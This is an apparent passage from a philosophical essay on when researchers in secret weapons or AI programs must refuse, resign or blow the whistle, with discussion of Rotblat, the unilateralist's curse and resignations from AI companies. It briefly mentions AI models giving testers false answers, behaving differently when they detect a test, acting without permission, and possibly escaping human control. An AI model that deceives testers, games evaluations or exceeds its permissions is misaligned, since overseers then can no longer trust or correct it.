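Exposure can bring much larger losses. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken publicly about the agency's torture of prisoners, faced up to 45 years in prison, away from his wife and five children, and millions of dollars in legal fees, according to Common Dreams (2015). In 2012 he pleaded guilty to revealing a covert officer's identity and accepted a sentence of two and a half years. The prosecutors had not threatened his children, but a father of five has more reason than a single man to take such a plea bargain, even if he thinks a jury might acquit him.

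The ordinary losses a family suffers when a researcher resigns seldom make refusal wrong. Parents sometimes give up a high salary to start a company or teach at a university, and few people think they have betrayed their children. If a mother may halve the family's income because she is bored with her job, she may also do it to stop working on a weapon. But if her daughter has a disease whose treatment the family couldn't afford without the insurance from that job, she may have to find another insured job before she resigns, and do as little as she can on the weapon until then.

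## How sure must a researcher be that a program is dangerous?

A mother who looks for another insured job so that she can leave a weapons program has already decided that the program is dangerous. The engineer with the faulty targeting system had test results that convinced her of the danger. A researcher in a real secret program is more likely to have one worrying result and a manager who tells her that another team is dealing with it.

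### What an insider can see

Secret programs guard against spies by dividing work into compartments and letting staff learn only what they need for their own tasks. An engineer may therefore know that a model gave its testers false answers without ever learning whether anyone fixed the problem. She cannot ask anyone outside the program to check her reasoning, and no independent reviewer publishes findings that she could compare with her own. Outside review can lapse even at a private laboratory. Nairobi Law Monthly repeats a *Financial Times* report from September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British government institute that tests AI systems for danger.

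Most whistleblowers know much more than a researcher who fears that next year's system will escape human control, because that researcher is making a prediction. In at least 90% of the cases Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and in 80% the wrongdoing was continuing rather than a single event. These whistleblowers could point to a fraud or an unsafe plant.

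Tests do not settle whether a program is dangerous. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government could safely run a single project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. She notes that new abilities can surprise a model's own developers, and that some models can tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and a failure may reveal only a fault that the developers can correct.

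### Why Rotblat left Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the usual example of a scientist who left a weapons program when the evidence changed. He was a Pole working in Liverpool when Germany overran Poland in September 1939. He had already realised that an atomic bomb might be possible and had agonised for months over whether to work on one. The German victory persuaded him that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He took the idea to the head of his laboratory, James Chadwick, and joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944.

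Once Rotblat saw how much money and labour the Americans needed, he doubted that Germany could do the same in the middle of a war. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, also describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. They were America's allies at the time, and Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed for nine more months. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes his explanation that he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut.

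The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, attributes his decision to intelligence that Chadwick shared with him in October 1944, which indicated that the Germans were not working on a bomb. An obituary in The New York Review of Books traces the news to Alsos, an American mission that found German research papers in Strasbourg, but Allied troops did not enter that city until late November. Rotblat was certain about October, and he may well have been right, because British intelligence had largely reached the same conclusion by early 1944. If so, he spent most of that year helping to build a bomb against a threat that a few officials had already discounted.

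When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos accused him of being a spy and produced a thick file as evidence. According to the file, he planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him on trips to Santa Fe, where he was helping a young woman in distress. Chadwick had approved the visits, but they broke a security rule. The agents had recorded dates and conversations that Rotblat could show were false, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless. The chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box of his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York, and he never recovered it. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

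Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a less heroic account of Rotblat's departure by his biographer Andrew Brown, who argues that officials partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home with what they knew, so Chadwick had a motive to remove all non-British members from his team, including Rotblat, who had refused British citizenship. This would help explain why Chadwick let him go, but it does not show that Rotblat wanted to stay.

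Rotblat's colleagues did not all have the same facts in 1944. Chadwick saw secret intelligence and shared some of it with Rotblat. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris writes that Groves tried to limit the news about Germany so that the scientists would keep working. But they kept working even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when everyone at Los Alamos knew that Hitler would never have a bomb.

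The reason Rotblat heard most often for continuing the work was curiosity about whether the theory would prove right. Other scientists thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He believed most had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use the weapon. Only those who feared for their careers could plead personal cost. Those thinking of Japan disagreed with him about the bomb's purpose, so more evidence about Germany would not have changed their minds.

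Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and he left only after hearing that it had given up. He needed much stronger evidence to leave than to join. This was defensible when he feared that Hitler would be the only one with the bomb. But a researcher in any arms race can reason the same way, and since rival governments seldom announce that they have stopped, that researcher may never get the evidence needed to leave.

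### What happens if she is wrong

If a researcher resigns over a danger that turns out to be imaginary, she loses some income and her employer has to replace her, but she can often return to the field later. If she publishes a secret file because of the same mistake, she cannot undo the disclosure, and other people may suffer.

Under the cost-limit rule, the engineer with the targeting system had a limit of five years of healthy life, and she would have lost two by refusing. If she is not certain that the fault is real, the limit shrinks in proportion to her confidence. At 40% confidence it is two years, so she has a duty to refuse if she is more than 40% sure. If she is less sure, she may still refuse, since she bears most of the loss herself.

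Suppose a researcher suspects a fault in a military AI system. If the fault is real, leaking the test results would save 200 years of other people's lives on average. But the leak would also show the enemy how to jam the system, and soldiers would lose 100 years of life as a result, whether or not the fault is real. If she is less than 50% sure of the fault, she can expect the leak to do more harm than good. Leaking would then be wrong, even if she is willing to go to prison for it.

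| Act | Who suffers if she is wrong | Can she undo it? | Evidence that could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the work | Mainly the researcher | Usually | A serious doubt that nobody has answered |
| Ask for a short halt | The program, which loses some time | Yes | One alarming result |
| Tell an inspector cleared to see secrets | Colleagues, who face an investigation | Partly | A specific concern that the inspector can check |
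| Publish secret material | Soldiers, informants, the public | No | Documents that outsiders can check, and a failed attempt to report officially |

Hastings-Woodhouse applies similar reasoning to halting a model's training. She would let even junior technical staff stop it immediately if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. A longer pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, perhaps with a written justification within the hour. Someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but a false alarm would waste very little time.

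Refusing on weak evidence can harm others. If Germany had been close to a bomb in 1944 and Rotblat had been indispensable, his departure from the Manhattan Project could have been a disaster. When an employee is easy to replace, her refusal does less harm if she is wrong about the danger and less good if she is right. Some refusals are also hard to reverse. A researcher who flees a closed state may never be able to go back, so she has reason to be surer of the danger before she leaves than someone who resigns from a job in London.

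A researcher who wants to keep her job may also judge the evidence too weak because she wants it to be. The mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talked himself out of his doubts about an old emigrant ship and collected the insurance when it sank. Clifford thought him guilty even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. A researcher who could have read the test log and chose not to is in a similar position. But if she asks for files outside her compartment, security officers may take her for a spy, so secrecy limits how much she can be expected to find out.

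### Evidence that would convince a stranger

Under De George's conditions, a researcher has a duty to go public only if her evidence is enough to "convince a reasonable, impartial observer that her view of the threat is correct", as TU Delft's engineering ethics course *When is whistle blowing morally required?* puts it. This condition protects innocent people from rumours and spares employees from ruining themselves over accusations that nobody will believe.

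In a secret program, few researchers could meet this condition lawfully, because they may not take out the documents that would convince others. The officials who run the program also decide what a researcher can prove. The philosopher Gene James objected to De George that someone without proof may still have a duty to alert people who could obtain it. Davis requires that a researcher's belief be justified and true, but not that she be able to prove it to others. Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* similarly defines a whistleblower as someone who passes on what she "justifiably believes" to be serious wrongdoing. An analyst who watched a test fail can be justified in believing that it failed even if a manager has since deleted the log. Davis's requirement that the belief also be true is less useful to her, because she can judge whether it is true only from the evidence she has.

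How much proof a researcher needs should depend on whom she tells. According to a summary by Aix-Marseille School of Economics, the philosophers Daniele Santoro and Manohar Kumar require a public disclosure to inform its audience and rest on adequate evidence. Newspaper readers cannot open the program's files, so she has to supply the evidence herself. An inspector with the right clearance can open them and only needs to know where to look. This assumes that the inspector wants to find out. Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, doubts that intelligence agencies will correct themselves, because they depend on secrecy and have to be ready to commit wrongs. If the inspector belongs to the agency that is hiding the danger, the researcher may still need evidence she can show the public.

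When nobody has broken a law, American law protects employees of Pentagon contractors only if they report a "substantial and specific danger." Hastings-Woodhouse expects AI researchers to have trouble meeting this test, since experts disagree about the risks and nobody can say exactly what form they will take or when they will appear. She cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

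The contractor statute already protects an employee who reasonably believes, even without proof, that her information is evidence of such a danger. The proposal would change what she has to believe. A case about the same phrase in the law for federal employees shows why this matters. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling *The Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court explained that judges should consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is, and Chambers later won her job back.

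Suppose a researcher thinks that a program has a one in ten chance of killing millions of people within eight years. The harm is clearly serious, but a judge might call it speculative and distant, and so not specific enough. Under the proposal, she would need only a reasonable belief that her report would lower that chance. This standard would protect almost any honest report about a powerful system. It would work well for reports to inspectors and members of Congress, but it would be too loose for publishing secrets because it doesn't account for the harm that publication can do.

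The law accepts less evidence for some refusals. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor after a colleague fell through it to his death. The Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, and the two men did not have to show that the screen would have given way. But the rule covers only danger to the workers themselves, so it would not protect an engineer who refuses a task out of fear for strangers.

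### The most alarmed of ten

Even a careful researcher has reason to distrust her own judgment if several colleagues could leak the same secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone but make different mistakes about what that is. The member who most overestimates the step's benefits will take it, even if all the others oppose it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

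Suppose that ten engineers on a secret program each consider leaking its test results, and that a leak would do one unit more harm than good. Each engineer estimates the leak's value independently, and their errors are random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each has about a 16% chance of overestimating the value by more than one unit and so wrongly favouring the leak. The chance that all ten judge correctly is only about 18%, so there is about an 82% chance that at least one will want to leak. With four engineers, the chance that at least one will want to leak is about half.

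The curse is much weaker for refusal, because if one of the ten resigns by mistake, the other nine carry on. Bostrom and colleagues extend their argument to anyone who can single-handedly spoil a joint effort, but few researchers are that hard to replace. This is another reason to accept weaker evidence for refusing than for exposing.

The simplest remedy is for the engineers to compare what they know. If they averaged their estimates, they would wrongly favour the leak less than once in a thousand times. If they voted, a majority of at least six of the ten would wrongly favour it only about once in 500 times. If they cannot talk, each can consider what it would mean if she were the only one in favour, and require a larger estimated benefit before she leaks. If each engineer leaked only when she estimated a benefit of more than one unit, the chance of a mistaken leak would fall from 82% to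 about 21%. She can also imagine how her colleagues would vote, or follow an existing law or custom that gives the decision to someone else.

Secrecy weakens all these remedies. Compartments may prevent the engineers from comparing notes, and one of them may not know whether three people or thirty have seen the results. Los Alamos officials silenced the one man who had drawn a different conclusion from the news about Germany, so his colleagues could not weigh his reasons. When people hide their doubts for fear of losing their clearance, a researcher can't easily guess how they would vote, and their silence is weak evidence that they think the program is safe.

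The choice of voters matters too. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. But outsiders cannot judge a document they have not read. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also concede that deferring to the group can strengthen groups that are already too powerful. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by walking out.

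Bostrom and colleagues admit that people who defied their peers have often turned out to be right, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, or that other pressures used to hold people back so strongly that the curse did some good. Such pressures still exist in state programs. An engineer who faces ten years in prison will leak only if she thinks the benefit is very large, so the danger of too many leaks is smaller than the 82% figure suggests. But the threat of prison deters timid people more than mistaken ones, and a reckless engineer may leak on evidence that a careful one would check first.

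### Agreeing about the danger and acting differently

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI do what its developers intend, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

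Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for the chance that AI wipes people out. Others think these numbers are much too high. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has said that an asteroid is more likely to do so. The computer scientist Cal Newport answered Coxon by recalling a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from AI that could rapidly improve itself. One failed prediction is weak evidence about the next, but it shows that working inside a laboratory does not make somebody a good forecaster. The published estimates could be too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to join its safety teams, or too low, because, according to Coxon, senior staff play down their fears in public.

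Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano agree that the danger is serious, but Coxon resigned, Hubinger stayed at a company he believes is trying its best, and Christiano announced that he was joining a safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit. They could all be acting reasonably if they disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside a laboratory or outside it. A researcher's duty to leave depends on how much her own program adds to the danger and what her departure would change, and she can't determine either from an estimate of the total risk from AI.

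Disagreement among experts should make a researcher less confident, but it may reduce her duty less than she expects. Suppose she puts the risk from her program at 10%, and a colleague whose judgment she trusts equally puts it at 0.1%. Taking the ordinary average lowers her estimate to about 5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the higher figure and would lower her estimate to 1%. The expected harm falls by half or by nine tenths, and the loss she must accept to avoid taking part falls with it. If she could easily find other work, even a 1% risk may leave her with a duty to refuse.

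Disagreement is a better reason for a researcher to hesitate over a leak, because a colleague who disagrees may know of a safeguard or a foreign threat that she has not heard about. It is also a reason to tell an inspector, who can question both of them. She may not be able to prove that a future system will escape control, but if five of the nine people who test it have said in writing that their tests could not detect the danger, she can prove that they said so.

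## Do catastrophic stakes make heroic refusal a duty?

A researcher who sees a 1% chance that her program will kill billions of people may have to give up her job, but it is less clear that she has to go to prison. Most philosophers would call going to prison heroic and therefore beyond duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, secular debate about such acts began only with J. O. Urmson's essay "Saints and Heroes" (1958). Urmson describes a soldier who throws himself on a grenade and a doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague. The doctor may say that he is only doing his duty, but nobody else could have told him it was his duty or reproached him if he had stayed at home.

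Urmson saw duties as the minimum rules people need to live together. He argued that people must be able to demand that others follow these rules, as they can demand payment of a debt, but can only hope for heroism. He also argued that the rules must be ones ordinary people can follow. He compared a morality that asks too much to Prohibition in the United States, when people got so used to breaking alcohol laws that they lost respect for the law in general. He also thought it better for people to choose a great sacrifice freely than to make it under pressure.

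Some of these reasons are weaker when billions of people may die. A rule against helping to kill everyone surely belongs among the minimum rules, even if keeping it sometimes demands great sacrifice. Prohibition made Americans careless about the law, but a heavy duty that falls on only a few hundred researchers will not make everyone else give up on morality. The public may also be in a better position to demand a sacrifice than the soldier's comrades are, because any of the comrades could throw himself on the grenade instead, while a member of the public cannot resign from a weapons laboratory in a researcher's place. Urmson's point about ordinary people's abilities still holds, though, because higher stakes do not make a frightened researcher braver.

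Some philosophers doubt that heroism is optional. A 2022 New Statesman article appeals to a paradox, which it credits to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that anyone who knows what would be morally best and deliberately does something else seems morally lazy. This is a fair complaint about a rich person who gives nothing to charity, but an odd one about someone who cannot face ten years in a prison colony.

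### Three ways the required sacrifice could grow

Suppose a researcher in a closed state works on a military AI system that could kill all eight billion people alive. The government would imprison her for refusing, which would be as bad for her as losing 20 years of healthy life. If each victim would otherwise have had 40 more healthy years, the harm, H, is 320 billion healthy years. She is helping to build the system, so k is 1/4, the weight used earlier for enabling harm. The remaining number, p, is the amount by which her refusal would lower the chance of the disaster.

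On a proportional model, the limit on what the researcher must sacrifice is k × p × H, however large that is. On a capped model, the limit grows in the same way but stops at a fixed maximum, say five years, so she may have to lose her career but never has to go to prison. On a threshold model, the cap applies only while the expected loss of life is fairly small. Suppose the cap stops applying once her refusal would save at least 1,000 lives on average, and the proportional limit applies from then on.

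| How much her refusal lowers the chance of disaster | Lives saved on average | Proportional limit | Capped limit | Threshold limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 80 million years | 5 years | 80 million years |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 80,000 years | 5 years | 80,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 80 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | about 10 months | about 10 months | about 10 months |

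She has a duty to refuse wherever the limit is above 20 years. On the proportional model, she has this duty if her refusal lowers the chance of disaster by at least one in four billion. On the capped model, she never has to go to prison, and on the threshold model, she has to go only in the top two rows.

Anyone who favours a threshold must also decide what counts towards it. The table uses the number of lives she would save on average. If it used the number of people in danger instead, the cap would not apply in any row, because the system threatens eight billion people whether or not she can do anything about it. Her limits would then be the same as on the proportional model. The average number saved seems the better measure, since it is hard to see why a danger she can barely affect should take away her right to look after herself.

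### Why the duty might rise

Peter Singer's principle, that we must prevent something bad unless we would have to sacrifice something comparable, leads to the proportional model with k set at 1. One can reject that principle and still find the capped model hard to accept, because it permits the researcher to let a distant city of a million people die even if she could certainly save it by going to prison.

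Another argument comes from threshold deontologists, who hold that some acts, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless the alternative is a catastrophe. If a catastrophe can override an innocent person's right not to be tortured, it can presumably override a researcher's permission to stay out of prison. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill similarly argue that personal permissions count for little when the stakes are high enough, though Andreas Mogensen has since argued against that principle.

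The legal theorist Larry Alexander objected that any such threshold is arbitrary. If a rescue would save one life too few to meet it, someone could meet it by deliberately endangering one more person. In the example, the researcher's limit would jump from five years to 10,000 years when the average number of lives saved rose from 999 to 1,000. A defender of thresholds could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually, perhaps from five years at 100 lives to a whole life at 10,000. The exact figures would still be arbitrary, but so is the legal age of adulthood.

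Conscription also suggests that the duty rises with the stakes. Many people think citizens must risk their lives to fight off a conqueror, but not for a smaller purpose. A conscript, however, shares the risk with most of his generation, and a government has decided that the war is necessary. A researcher who refuses alone takes the risk while her colleagues keep their salaries, and she has only her own judgment to rely on.

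### Fair shares

The philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to do more to help others than she would have to do if everyone did their part. Suppose 100 auditors, none of whom helped to build the system, have seen evidence that it could kill everyone. If they all published the evidence together, the government could hardly imprison them all, and each might suffer a loss as bad as losing one year of healthy life. On Murphy's view, none of them has to accept a greater loss than that to help others. If 99 keep quiet and the remaining auditor would lose 20 years by publishing alone, she does not have to publish.

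Limiting each auditor's duty to her share is fair between the auditors, but it can leave people in danger without help. Suppose two strangers come upon two drowning children, and one stranger walks away. If the other has to do only her share, she is allowed to save one child and leave the second to drown. Few people would accept that, and it is no easier to accept when the whole population is in danger.

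Murphy's principle also applies only to duties to help. It cannot excuse an engineer who keeps building the system because her colleagues do, just as seeing nine people push a boulder onto a crowd would not excuse someone for joining them. So when the stakes are large, she still has a duty to refuse, even if the principle limits the auditors' duty to speak to their fair share.

*Moral demands and the far future* (Mogensen, 2020) raises a different problem for fair shares. Southan's *Summary* of the paper explains that "everyone" has to include later generations. If they all did their part to protect and improve the future, it would probably be longer and better, so our duty to safeguard it would become larger rather than smaller. This is a serious objection if the duty is to make the whole future as good as possible. It matters less for one dangerous program, because if everybody working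 on it did their part, the work would stop and nothing more would be required of them.

### Replacement by someone less careful

In the cases so far, the researcher's refusal has always helped at least a little, but it can also do harm. Suppose the chance of disaster falls by three in a million if her post stays empty and rises by one in a million if a less careful person takes it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, her refusal lowers the chance of disaster by one in a million, as in the second row of the table. If there is only a 20% chance that the post stays empty, her refusal raises the chance of disaster by one in five million, which means 1,600 more deaths on average.

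With so many lives at stake, a small change in a researcher's guess about who would replace her can turn a duty to leave into a duty to stay. On the proportional model, the duty to stay could be as demanding as the duty to go to prison. She might have to remain in a job that was ruining her health because her successor would skip the safety tests.

Bernard Williams resisted this reasoning in George's case, but he did not think that avoiding a part in harm always takes priority. In another of his examples, a traveller named Jim can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth. If he refuses, a soldier will shoot all 20. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, although he objected to how quickly a utilitarian would reach that answer. If saving 19 people can justify killing someone, saving 1,600 can surely justify staying in a job. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas a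 researcher can only guess what her successor would do, and her guess is suspect when it lets her keep her salary.

### Tiny chances and the far future

On the proportional model, the researcher must go to prison if doing so would lower the chance of disaster by one in a billion. Others at the laboratory, such as a cook, might have the same duty if a hunger strike had the same chance of stopping the work. Most people would call this fanatical, and one response is to ignore any chance below some level, such as one in a million. But if 1,000 researchers each ignore a one-in-a-billion chance, they may together give up a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone.

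Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard the problem is to avoid. Most people would give up the certainty of preventing a disaster for a 99% chance of preventing one ten times as large, and would make a similar trade again. After 2,000 such trades, they would have only about one chance in 500 million of preventing an unimaginably large disaster. Anyone who thinks this is a bad result must reject at least one of the trades, though each looks sensible.

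Lack of knowledge is a more practical difficulty for a real researcher than the paradox. She cannot tell a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the disaster from a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it, for instance by provoking her government to hurry. When she has no evidence either way, the two roughly cancel. She could, however, have evidence for a one-in-1,000 chance, such as her team having failed for months to solve a problem before she joined.

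The table also leaves out future people. Suppose the disaster would prevent 100 trillion people from being born, each of whom would have lived 80 years. The proportional model would then require the researcher to go to prison even if refusing lowered the chance of disaster by only one in 100 trillion. In the last row of the table, her limit would rise from ten months to about 20,000 years. She would also save about 1,000 future lives on average, so the cap in the threshold model would fail too.

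A duty this demanding would apply to other people as well as researchers. Mogensen argues that utilitarianism seems to put improving the long-term future ahead of helping people who are badly off now. Southan adds that economists who give future generations equal weight find that each generation should save between 50% and 97.5% of its income. Letting people give extra weight to their own interests, as Scheffler proposed, does little to reduce these demands. Southan writes that we would have to count our own lives a hundred million times as heavily as future ones to protect ordinary life.

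*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd, 2021) defends the unpopular view that we have a stronger duty to save people who are closer to us in time. A modestly stronger duty is plausible, but it would not offset 100 trillion lives. Others say that people who never exist cannot complain that nobody created them. This would keep duties to the far future from dominating everyone's life, but it would not release the researcher from her duty, because eight billion living people are enough to produce the limits in the table. The capped model limits what she must sacrifice for present and future people, but only by permitting her to leave the distant city to die.

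### Paying the full price for half the good

Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) concerns people who make a great sacrifice but do less good with it than they could. A building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can save one or both of them, but will lose his arms either way. Most people would say that he may walk past, because he has no duty to sacrifice his arms. They would also say that he may not save just one child, since he could save the second without further harm to himself. It seems to follow that if he won't save both children, he should save neither, which is absurd.

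A researcher could face the same problem if her program had two dangerous systems. Suppose she would get the same prison sentence for publishing one set of test results or both, and she leaves out the second because a friend built that system. If her duty did not require her to go to prison, she could have kept quiet about both systems without doing wrong. Yet publishing only one set seems wrong, although it protects more people than silence does. Horton's solution is that someone willing to make the sacrifice ought to save both children. On this view, the researcher should have published both sets of results, but the fact that she didn't gives nobody a reason to wish she had kept quiet.

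Horton's puzzle does not arise if the second file would add years to the researcher's sentence, because the extra loss may be more than she has to accept. It also does not arise if the stakes are so high that she has a duty to go to prison, because silence is then wrong too, and worse than publishing only one file. The puzzle therefore arises only below the threshold or under a cap, where she may still choose to do nothing.

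### Leaving or staying at a frontier company

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic cost him money rather than his freedom. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and that he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Suppose this loss was as bad for him as losing six months of healthy life. With the numbers in the table, he would have had a duty to leave on all three models if leaving lowered the chance of disaster by at least one in 160 billion. When the sacrifice is this small, the dispute is about whether leaving makes the disaster less or more likely, rather than about how much morality can demand.

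The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued for leaving frontier AI companies in an open letter on 8 October (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*). He says the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with preparing the next model for release. He thinks that neither the United States nor China, and none of the companies, is prepared to build self-improving AI safely. He therefore rejects executives' claim that the United States must get there before China, and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to get there first. If he is right, a careful researcher who stays makes a dangerous project look more responsible without making it safe.

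Bengio also offers these researchers other work. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that remains under human control, and he writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. A company can replace a researcher who leaves, but LawZero gains someone it might not otherwise have found. Bengio has an interest in recruiting these researchers, though they have a financial interest in staying where they are.

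The best argument for staying is that insiders can do things outsiders can't. Bengio grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. Their warnings also carry unusual weight. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety protest by staff of the leading AI companies since 2023, and partly attributes the stronger response to it than to earlier protests to public support from Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that senior employees were the most worried. Coxon's warning might have had less effect if everyone who agreed with him had already left.

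Insiders may also have changed what the companies did. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, so any effect on the overall pace was probably small.

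Staying also carries a moral risk that a count of lives leaves out. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left for METR, an independent organisation that tests how dangerous AI systems are, where he can still use his knowledge to make AI safer without helping Anthropic to compete. This avoids much of the problem, but there are not enough such jobs for everybody who feels trapped.

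Coxon said in an interview carried by The Bhutanese that many colleagues agreed with him about the danger. He said they stayed because they had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Making the work safer is the ordinary case for staying, but accepting the race as inevitable is fatalism, which is a much weaker argument. A fatalist thinks that leaving would change nothing, but with eight billion lives at stake, she would have to be almost certain of that before a few months' pay could outweigh the chance that she is wrong.

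Someone who says that staying helps should be able to point to evidence, such as a release that managers delayed because of her tests. If she has found none after several years, Bengio's argument probably applies to her. The kind of work matters too. Coxon researched how to train more capable models, while Hubinger works on safety, so both could be right when Coxon says his job added to the danger and Hubinger says his reduces it.

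### Duty, blame and praise

Urmson thought it significant that nobody could reproach the doctor for staying away from the plague city. But people may withhold blame from someone who had a duty and an excuse for failing in it. If refusing would lower the chance that everyone dies by one in 1,000, a researcher who doesn't refuse because she can't face prison may well have failed in a duty, though she deserves little blame because most people would have been just as frightened.

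Higher stakes add most to blame when the sacrifice is small. A researcher who believes her work may help kill billions, and who stays only until her shares vest, has a much worse excuse than one who stays because the police have threatened her son. Blame also depends on what she believes and how honestly she reached that belief. Bengio admits that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years so he could keep doing work he loved. He also declines to judge the people who stay at the frontier companies. This is consistent with his appeal, because he can think they ought to leave without thinking they are bad people.

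Praise depends much more on what people give up, and why, than on how many lives are in danger. A researcher who goes to prison over a system that threatens 50 civilians is as brave as one who does so over a system that threatens everybody. Both are brave even if going to prison was their duty. Archer's *Heroic Supererogation* treats what heroes say about their own acts as a philosophical puzzle. Bengio gives a mild example in his letter, where he writes that "it felt like I had no choice" when he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks of AI. That may have been true as a matter of conscience, but he did not face prison, and many colleagues with the same evidence chose differently.

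A researcher who leaves a dangerous program for an equally well-paid job nearby may do more good than someone who goes to prison for a protest that nobody hears about. She did what she should by leaving, though it didn't take much courage.

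## Do professional codes, oaths and pledges raise the duty?

In 2018 Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. If such weapons are wrong, he already had a duty not to build them. Signing may have required him to give up more to fulfil that duty than a colleague who had signed nothing, or it may only have made the duty harder for him to deny. Professional codes raise the same question for many more researchers, most of whom have never signed anything.

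### Promises, roles and reliance

York's night guard has to blow her horn even if the attackers may kill her, because she agreed to do it in return for the same protection from others. Most promises require much less. Someone who promised to meet a friend for lunch doesn't have to drive through a flood to get there. How much more a promise requires someone to sacrifice depends on what losses she knew she was accepting and on what other people gave up because they trusted her.

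A promise can also matter when refusing would achieve nothing. Under the cost-limit rule, an engineer with a perfect replacement has no duty to refuse, because p is zero. But if she has promised not to take part, the fact that somebody else would have done the work does not excuse her. Similarly, a man who has promised his wife to stop gambling cannot excuse a bet because the bookmaker had other customers. The engineer's promise might oblige her to take a worse-paid job, but hardly to go to prison, unless she knew when she made it that keeping it would probably lead to prison.

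Researchers also make promises to their employers, such as the secrecy agreement that comes with an American security clearance. If promises bind even when keeping them brings hardship, so does this agreement. It creates a much weaker obligation when the secret is a crime, because making someone promise to keep quiet about a murder gives nobody a right to that silence. But when a program is dangerous and lawful, the agreement is a reason not to expose it, though a researcher can still resign without breaking the promise. Secrecy agreements therefore widen the gap between the duty to refuse and the duty to expose.

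Some jobs require people to accept danger. A firefighter must enter buildings that a passer-by may stay out of, because she is trained for the danger and knew about it when she took the job. In 1847 the American Medical Association's first code required doctors to keep treating patients in an epidemic "even at the jeopardy of their own lives". Few AI researchers have accepted a job on such terms. A safety tester comes closest. Her employer pays her to find dangers, so an angry manager or a lost bonus is no excuse for leaving a failed test out of her report, but the role gives her no reason to expect prison.

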